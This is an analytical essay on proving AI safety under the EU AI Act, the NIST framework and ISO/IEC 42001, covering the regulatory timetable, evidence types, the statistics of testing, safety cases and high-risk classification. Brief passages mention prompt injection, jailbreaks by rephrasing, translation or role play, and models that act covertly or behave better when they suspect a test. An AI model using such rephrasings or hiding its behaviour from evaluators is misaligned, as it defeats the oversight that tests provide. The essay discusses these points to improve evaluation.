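# Demonstrating AI system safety under the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

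## The three frameworks and the force each one has

An organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence may have to convince a regulator, a customer or a court that its system is acceptably safe. The records it relies on, such as test results, risk files, logs and audit reports, are its safety evidence. Three documents largely shape what these records contain. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a 2024 law with fines for violations. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, also from 2023, and an organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the requirements.

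The three frameworks overlap a good deal in content, so a test report on a bank's credit-scoring model could be useful under all of them. They differ in what happens if the bank has no such report. Under the AI Act, once the relevant duties apply, an authority can fine the company responsible and order the system off the market. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can withhold a certificate. Under the NIST framework, nothing happens unless a contract or a law obliges the bank to follow it.

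### The basic terms

Duties under the AI Act depend on an organisation's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. If a software company sells a credit-scoring tool to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds the tool for its own use is both. The provider has most of the duties to produce safety evidence.

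The European Commission's overview *AI Act* distinguishes four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk uses, limited-risk uses, and uses with minimal or no risk. The Act's main safety requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these stand alone, such as software for scoring credit, sorting CVs or marking exams. Others are part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Whether a system is high-risk depends on two annexes to the Act and on what the provider intends the system to do.

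Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. Suppose the software company tests its credit-scoring tool and corrects the errors it finds, and a bank employee reviews every refusal. Some creditworthy applicants will still be refused a loan. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to judge whether this remaining risk is acceptable.

A management system is an organisation's documented policies, roles, processes and reviews for a subject, here AI. An audit checks records and practice against stated criteria, and the auditor may be a member of the organisation's staff, a customer or an independent body. An auditor of the bank's management system would ask who reviews the refusals, how often, and where the bank keeps the results. Measuring how often the tool makes a wrong decision about an applicant is a separate job, which the auditor may never do.

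### The AI Act

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies in every member state without national legislation to implement it. Its high-risk rules apply to each system individually, so a provider with ten high-risk systems has to show that each one meets the requirements, however well run the company is as a whole.

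Checks on a high-risk system begin before it reaches the market, with a conformity assessment of whether it meets the Act's requirements. In many cases the provider carries out the assessment alone. Among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, called a notified body. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which often also involves a notified body.

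Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities take over. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems in their place, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, expanded that role in July 2026. With some exceptions, the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising an AI system when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it (a model that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots). The same holds for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff.

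Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fines:

- For a prohibited practice, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.
- For breach of most other duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, €15 million or 3%.
- For incorrect or misleading information given to authorities, €7.5 million or 1%.

The higher figure is the ceiling for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. The Omnibus extended the lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", a new category of companies with fewer than 750 employees, except in cases of prohibited practices. The AI Office can also impose daily penalty payments on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. For many providers, a fine may well matter less than the authorities' power to have a system withdrawn or recalled, since that ends its sales.

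### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Most of this machinery has no practical effect yet for high-risk systems, because the Omnibus postponed the main requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Commentaries disagree about when the EU adopted the Omnibus. According to the Official Journal, Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

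| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty on AI literacy, and the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on authorities, notified bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, above all the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
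| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of synthetic content by generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

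So in December 2026 a company can already be fined for a prohibited practice or for unmarked synthetic images, while the provider of a CV-sorting tool does not yet have to hold the technical documentation that the Act will require. The AI literacy duty, which already applies, has become lighter. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, and now they must take measures to support it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) interprets this as requiring them to document training and awareness programmes, but not to certify that any individual is competent.

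The dates for high-risk systems also matter less for older systems than the table suggests. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before its date stays outside the new requirements until its design changes significantly. One unit is enough to qualify, so a provider that sells a single copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can still sell the same type and model in 2029 without a conformity assessment under the Act. A buyer in 2029 might therefore find that the seller lawfully has none of the Act's documentation. Providers that rework their systems often will probably not keep this exemption for long, and systems meant for public authorities lose it in August 2030.

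In the recitals that open the regulation, the legislators explain that they moved the dates because the means of showing compliance were not ready. The Act requires, for instance, that a high-risk system be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree, which is too general for a provider to design a test from. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. They also carry a presumption of conformity, which means that once the Official Journal cites a standard, the law assumes that whoever follows it meets the requirements it covers. These standards were late, and so was the Commission's alternative guidance. Several member states had also been slow to set up the authorities responsible for supervision and for approving notified bodies. The European Union concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised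 the cost of compliance without good reason.

Companies had made similar complaints in the consultations the Commission held before proposing the change in November 2025. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also lists the missing technical standards among the causes of the delay. Another firm, White & Case, reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that legislators then separated the AI amendments from a wider package on digital law and passed them quickly, so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old one arrived. The rest of that package, which includes changes to EU data protection law, is still under negotiation.

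The legislators kept the core of the high-risk requirements but postponed the deadlines by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and a year for AI in regulated products. The new dates apply even if the standards are not finished. The recitals only urge the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time, and some of it is due late anyway. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before the first providers need it. If the standards are delayed again, providers will have to interpret the requirements themselves, or the EU will have to postpone them a second time.

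### The NIST framework

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It does not regulate companies. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a framework for AI risk. NIST wrote the text over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is meant for organisations of any size in any sector.

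The NIST framework describes how an organisation finds and handles the risks of AI, and divides this process into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. The other three can be applied to a particular system. "Map" means understanding the system's context and what could go wrong, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. NIST leaves the organisation to decide how much of this to adopt and how much risk to tolerate.

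Nobody checks whether a company follows the NIST framework. NIST issues no certificates and imposes no penalties, so a company's statement that it follows the framework is, on its own, only a description of its own practice. The framework can gain legal weight only from outside, for example when a statute refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract.

NIST has also announced that it is revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is hard to predict how much this will change the evidence that organisations collect. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST could delete every mention of diversity without changing that passage. A broader revision might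 weaken it. Either way, a company that sells high-risk systems in Europe will still need to examine its data for bias, because the AI Act requires providers to do so. In April 2026, according to its main *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST also released a concept note for a version tailored to operators of critical infrastructure.

US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI since President Trump told them to in an executive order of 29 September 2026. The change is meant to "reflect the transformative capabilities of these technologies" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, so for now the new term covers the same systems and changes no legal duty.

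### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies that bring together national standards organisations. They published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, in December 2023. It belongs to the same family as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, which many large companies already know. The requirements apply to the organisation, whose management must, among other things, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits and correct problems. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can apply the standard and choose which parts of its business the management system will cover.

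An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 and tell others that it does without being certified, which leaves it in much the same position as one that follows the NIST framework. Certification adds an outside check. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, audit organisations and issue the certificates, and in most countries an accreditation body checks whether the certifiers are competent. A certificate normally runs for three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The organisation chooses its certifier and pays for the certification and audits.

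When auditors find that a requirement is not met, they record a nonconformity, which the organisation has to correct. If it fails to, the certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate. The organisation is not fined, but it may lose business, and how much depends on whether its customers insist on a certificate.

Companies can often use one set of procedures for ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from an ISO/IEC standard and has committed to keeping the framework aligned with international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is less closely linked to the AI Act. It gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, and European standards bodies have written a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems must have. A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have some of the necessary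 procedures in place by December 2027, but it will still need a conformity assessment for every high-risk system that the new rules cover.

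## What counts as demonstrating that an AI system is safe

The provider of a credit-scoring tool might hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a folder of test results and a year of complaint records from the bank that uses the tool. Each is evidence of safety, but each supports a different claim. The certificate is process evidence, which shows that an organisation followed a procedure for finding and handling risks. The test results are system evidence, which shows how the tool performed on defined tests. The complaint records are outcome evidence, which shows what happened when people used it.

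A provider's risk process, its test results and the outcomes of using its system can each be good while another is bad. Suppose a provider holds every risk meeting and signs every form, but finds in testing that its tool refuses one in ten creditworthy applicants. The provider retrains the tool, which then passes a test on salaried employees, but the bank also uses it for self-employed people and refuses many who would have repaid. A rival with no risk procedure sells a tool that draws no complaints for a year, perhaps by luck, or perhaps because refused applicants never learn that the decision was wrong.

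Outcome evidence is closest to what most people mean by safety, but it arrives after the harm and is often incomplete. A bank can see whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Process evidence is the weakest guide to whether any single system is safe. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) points out that an organisation can comply with ISO standards while the system it deploys is biased or unsafe in a particular setting. Process evidence helps indirectly, since a bank that reviews refusals every month is more likely to notice the problem with self-employed applicants.

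### What each framework asks, and who sets the threshold

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the system's residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", in the words of the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The NIST framework calls for an organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe and that its residual risk does not exceed the organisation's own tolerance, according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, and an organisation that meets them can produce evidence of "its responsibility and accountability", according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023).

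Under all three frameworks, the organisation that wants the system to pass initially sets the threshold. Article 9 of the EU AI Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the provider chooses its own metrics and probabilistic thresholds, which it must fix before testing. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that no public authority has to approve the system in advance, because the Act relies on standards and conformity assessment. A notified body, where one is involved, may question the provider's judgment, and a market surveillance authority may do so later.

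NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that laws and sector rules can influence an organisation's risk tolerance under the NIST framework. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to compare its AI risks with risk criteria, and according to the compliance firm Speeki, those criteria depend on the organisation's appetite for risk. An auditor can object if the criteria are missing or staff ignore them, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for a credit-scoring tool. Two providers of similar tools could therefore accept wrongful refusal rates of 2% and 5% respectively, and both could have a complete risk file.

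### The inference from compliance to safety

To get from "this system complies" to "this system is safe", one has to assume several things:

1. The provider identified the risks that matter.
2. The tests measure those risks.
3. The test conditions match the conditions of use.
4. The system does not change after the tests.
5. The records are true.

If all of these assumptions hold, the system is about as safe as the records indicate. Whether that is safe enough still depends on the threshold. Each assumption can fail even in a company that has done its paperwork carefully.

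Providers can only list the risks they think of. Article 9 requires them to cover known or reasonably foreseeable risks, but only those that better design or better information could reasonably reduce. For a credit-scoring tool the list is probably fairly complete, because lenders have long experience of how scoring goes wrong. Listing the risks is harder for systems built on large language models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what such models can do after training them. Some weaknesses appear only in conditions close to real use. One is prompt injection, where the system obeys instructions hidden in a document it reads.

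The frameworks allow for an incomplete list of risks. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate further risks that monitoring reveals after sale, and NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure. This works well for harms that start small and get reported, but it helps little with a harm that is severe the first time it happens.

Tests may also measure the wrong thing. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed and the rest are employees, a tool that is right about 95% of applicants could still be wrong about 32% of the self-employed and only 2% of employees. NIST warns that measurements can miss differences between groups, and that people can game them. With language models, the result often depends on how a request is worded. A model may refuse a dangerous request in its usual form but answer it when someone puts it in the past tense, translates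 it or presents it as role play. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore distinguishes refusing particular formulations from reliably avoiding the harm.

One remedy is to check whether the test can detect the fault it is meant to find. Breaking results down by group would expose the problem with the self-employed. For language models, Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a reference model that is known to have the fault. Suppose the procedure produces the harmful behaviour in 90% of attempts on unsafe models and 10% of attempts on acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If the procedure produced the behaviour in 85% of attempts on acceptable models, a clean result would be only one and a half times as likely, and would be weak evidence that a model is acceptable. According to Kaur,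 laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures find the fault.

Even a good measure can mislead if the test inputs differ from what users send. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on the method, and less than 0.06 to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble those of real attackers. But without some reason to think that test conditions resemble real use, a test with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also found in *EvalDetectBench* that newer language models are better than their predecessors at telling a test from real use. In *SayDo* (2026), three models acted unsafely less often when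 they suspected a test.

A conventional scoring model that receives only a row of figures cannot suspect that it is being tested. For systems that might, *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) examines which conclusions from tests still hold. If a model does something dangerous in a test, this still shows that it can do it. A finding that the model rarely does it is less reliable. In the paper's worked example, a model acts covertly in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use.

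Their remedy is to give the model the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and to report the difference. This seems right where possible, but some test tasks have no realistic counterpart. Similarly, Article 9 of the EU AI Act permits testing in real-world conditions, and NIST asks organisations to measure performance in conditions similar to deployment and to document how far the results can be generalised.

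An AI system may change after it passes its tests. Many applications run on another company's language model, which Lee and colleagues note may be updated without notice. Other systems keep learning while in use. A buyer can ask for a fixed version and repeat the tests at every update, and Article 9 treats risk management as a continuous process with regular reviews. Outsiders may still find it hard to tell whether the provider keeps this up, since conformity assessments are, according to *AI Deployment Authorisation*, "document-based and episodic". Even a fixed version can become less reliable when conditions change. For example, a scoring tool tested on applications from an economic boom can misjudge people in a recession.

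Finally, the provider writes most of the records and has an interest in what they show. Forgery is probably less common than a true record that omits something. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many of those were harmful, which is the figure users would need because they receive individual responses.

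One safeguard is to make providers fix their thresholds before testing, so that they cannot choose them to suit the results. NIST observes that independent reviewers can reduce bias and conflicts of interest, and authorities can fine a company that misleads them. But reviewers often see only what the provider gives them, and under the AI Act many providers will carry out the conformity assessment alone. In those cases, the records are assumed to be true mainly because providers fear being caught if they falsify them.

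### What a clean test result supports

Some failures should never happen, such as scoring an applicant on another person's records. Suppose the provider runs n independent tests for this failure and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

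(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a provider that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that "zero events detected" does not mean a treatment never causes the effect.

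Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can mean many failures when a system makes many decisions. If the bank makes 2,000 decisions a day, the test result is compatible with two failures a day, or 730 a year. The true figure may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot show that. To support a claim of less than one failure a year, the provider would need about 2.2 million tests without a failure.

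Kaur also calculated how often a system with a given failure rate would pass every test by chance:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The smaller numbers of tests are realistic. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of harmful prompts, has 520, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Kaur concludes that suites of this size are informative about common failures but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If a system passes every AdvBench test, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000.

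These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they often are not. Testers tend to write a few templates and vary them, and a system that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the next. If 3,000 tests come in groups of ten variants, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry roughly as much information as 1,600 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 530. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but correlation of this kind clearly raises the bound.

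Language models are also harder to test because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of responses even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and shows that asking each question only a few times can miss these failures. Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses, which would not count as failures under a definition limited to harmful content but might all count as failures for a hospital that relies on the answers.

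### Safety cases

If testing alone cannot rule out a rare failure, the provider has to combine it with other evidence, such as design limits, human checks and monitoring, and explain why the combination is enough. A safety case sets out that explanation as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Industries from car making to healthcare have since adopted them.

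A common format consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For the credit-scoring tool, one claim might be that it almost never scores an applicant on someone else's records. The evidence could be the 3,000 clean tests and trials of a separate check that compares names and dates of birth and catches 99% of mix-ups. The argument connecting them is that if the tool confuses at most 1 applicant in 1,000 and the check misses 1 mix-up in 100, about 1 decision in 100,000 goes wrong, or one every 50 days at 2,000 decisions a day. This holds only if the check does not tend to fail on the same files as the tool, such as those of a father and son with the same name. A reviewer can see and challenge this assumption, which would be much harder with a test report and a design document in separate folders.

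One weakness of safety cases is that people usually write them to reach a conclusion they already want. Engineers call a case "paper safety" when it only rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for advanced AI risk this because developers tend to write them around the decision to release a finished model. They think a safety case should accompany a system from early design until it is retired. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step among many.

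That comparison has limits because engineers design an engine to a specification and can trace many of its possible failures to particular parts, whereas Lee and colleagues stress that nobody specifies a large language model's behaviour line by line. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against, so the argument is often comparative, for example that the system is no worse than the human process it replaces. This is weaker than showing that a design meets its specification, and it depends on how good the human process was. It may still be the best argument available, and a safety case at least makes the comparison explicit.

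None of the three frameworks requires a safety case. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a documented risk management system and tests, but no single argument that connects them. The NIST framework comes closest with its wording that a system "is demonstrated to be safe", but it doesn't specify what form the demonstration should take. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a statement of applicability, in which an organisation lists its controls and justifies including or excluding each one. This statement can be complete without showing that any particular system is safe. Feakins and colleagues note that some AI developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have included safety cases in their safety policies. A bank that wants a safety case for its credit-scoring tool will have to ask the provider for one or write its own.

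## Which systems and which firms the EU AI Act binds

The AI Act puts most duties on the providers of high-risk systems, so a firm needs to know whether its system is high-risk and whether the firm itself counts as the provider or only as a deployer. The firm's location matters little, since a Californian company that sells a CV-sorting tool in Germany has the same duties as a German one.

A system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) because of the product it belongs to, or under Article 6(2) because of its intended use. The main guide to both provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The Commission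 took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The draft was still the latest version in early December. It predates the Digital Omnibus, so some of the wording it explains has since changed.

### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product, or a product in its own right, covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I. That law must also require an outside body to carry out a conformity assessment of the product. The Annex I laws cover products including toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment, cars and aircraft. An AI system that monitors gas levels and shuts down equipment is a safety component, while diagnostic software can be a medical device in its own right.

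Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards. The European Commission considers that the AI in such a product can still be high-risk, because the law subjects the product to extra scrutiny either way. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that manufacturers keep this choice, as long as they also follow standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements. A toy could therefore contain a high-risk AI system that no outside body has examined. Article 6(1) does not apply to the AI in a product that needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

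High-risk status has little direct effect on cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to these products, which fall under Section B of Annex I. The EU is instead writing matching requirements into the sector laws, so a maker of factory robots will find its AI requirements in machinery law.

### The new definition of a safety component

The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. It did not define "safety function", and legislators worried that this omission would make the high-risk category too large. Under the amended definition, a component fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent harm to people or property, or to make such harm less likely or less serious. A new Article 6(1a) also excludes systems that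 are used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

However, the legislators kept the test of what happens when a component fails, and Article 6(1b) applies it even to convenience and efficiency features. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel. The system has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. A system that adjusts the heating to a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. Both examples predate the Omnibus, but the answers should be the same under the new wording.

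The change therefore seems fairly modest. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises providers to check whether systems they had classed as safety components still qualify. For that check, a provider needs an analysis of how the system could fail and who might be hurt, in addition to its own statement of purpose.

The amendment also creates uncertainty about property. The definition covers danger to "persons or property", but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". If an efficiency feature could damage a building by failing but could not injure anyone, one could read the definition as covering it, or read Article 6(1a) as excluding it, in which case nothing in Article 6(1b) would bring it back.

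### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if its intended purpose includes a use that the annex names. In insurance, for example, the annex names risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not for car or home policies. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it under certain conditions.

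Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. A tool for ranking job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV, because the review does not change what the tool is for. The European Commission treats human involvement as relevant only to the Article 6(3) exemption, and only as a sign of how limited the system's task is.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

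A provider may exempt a system with a use listed in Annex III if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples in this table come from the European Commission's draft.

| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Files visa documents into fixed folders | Labels the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in finished work | Proposes a substantially different result |
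| It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Checks completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Derives criteria from old decisions and proposes a new assessment |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Shows an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends a decision on the case |

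The Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one. If the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together.

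A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting whether they will repay a loan is. This rule probably excludes most scoring tools. It can also apply when the people being profiled are the ones who make the decisions. For example, a tool that audits past hiring with anonymised data can be exempt, but not if it evaluates individual recruiters.

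Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but before selling the system they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. In the Commission's view, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, identify the exemption condition it meets, and explain why it does not profile anyone. A market surveillance authority can ask for this document and overrule the provider, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements. A deployer can look up the exemption in the database but must ask the provider for the full reasoning.

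### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the duties of a provider if it does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
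- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it has to help its successor. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A provider that refuses now risks a fine. However, it does not have to help if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that does so anyway takes on all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

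The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, firms have little official guidance on what counts as rebranding, modifying or repurposing.

### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system that was lawfully on the market or in service before the new dates is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Prohibited practices are illegal regardless of the system's age.

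A recital of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. In a recital of the Omnibus, however, the European Union wrote that the exception lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", which would seem to rule out even small changes. The amended Article 111(2) still refers to "significant changes", and a recital cannot override an article, so the more lenient reading is probably correct. The difference matters a good deal to providers that update their software every few weeks. The European Commission adds that existing EU financial law will be relevant in judging whether a change to a credit-scoring system is significant.

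### Hard cases

Suppose a recruiter pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the five best candidates. Annex III covers the ranking of applicants, and since ranking them is profiling, the exemption does not apply. It is less clear who the provider is. According to the European Commission, a general-purpose system is itself high-risk if the vendor presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertising promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) thinks consistent exclusion may be hard to achieve, because many vendors explicitly mention recruitment or public-sector decisions in their marketing. On this reading, the vendor is the provider and the recruiter's employer is a deployer.

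A vendor could reply that the Act defines a system's purpose as the use "intended by the provider", and that saying nothing about recruitment is not an intention. The employer would then have changed the purpose and become the provider. The employer also becomes the provider if the vendor clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials. The vendor's argument is closer to the wording of the definition, but the Commission's reading puts the duties on the company best able to test the model. Whether one recruiter's improvised use "modifies" the purpose is also unsettled, and the employer may have to do something more deliberate, such as setting up the chatbot as a screening tool. An applicant who asks the same chatbot to improve a CV creates no high-risk system, because the employer has no control over that use.

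Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, except AI used to detect financial fraud. A tool that spots forged payslips is therefore not high-risk, even though its alert may lead a bank to refuse an applicant a loan. The European Commission requires fraud detection to be the tool's main purpose. If it is, the tool stays outside Annex III even when the bank uses its output to assess creditworthiness.

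This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that systems which jointly influence a decision count as one. If a bank feeds a fraud score into its credit score, it could argue that only the credit model is high-risk, while an authority could argue that the combination is. The bank has the better case if the fraud tool is a separate product, since the passage on fraud is more specific. Its case is much weaker if a single model estimates both fraud and default. Insurers have less room for this argument because, as William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* points out, there is no fraud exception for life and health insurance. A pricing tool with a fraud feature therefore remains high-risk unless the feature is really a separate system.

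Hospital software that books appointments or estimates recovery times to plan bed use is not high-risk under Annex III. Software that decides which patients in the emergency department come first is high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. If it does make one, it may be a medical device, and Article 6(1) applies if the device needs an outside assessment. According to the European Commission, a tool that transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, but one that uses keywords to help judge how serious the emergency is falls under Annex III.

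A scheduling tool that reads referral letters and moves urgent patients forward is a borderline case. The Commission leaves appointment scheduling out of Annex III partly because it has nothing to do with life-threatening emergencies, and that reasoning may hold for a dermatology clinic's waiting list. But a tool that infers urgency from symptoms may well be a medical device, so the hospital should not rely on the label "scheduling" to classify it.

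The last case is a bank that fine-tunes a bought model, training it further on the bank's own data. Article 25(1) does not mention fine-tuning, so the bank's obligations depend on what it bought and how it intends to use it. If it trains a general language model to assess loan applicants, it has built a credit-scoring system for its own use and is the provider, whereas the same model trained to summarise meetings is not high-risk.

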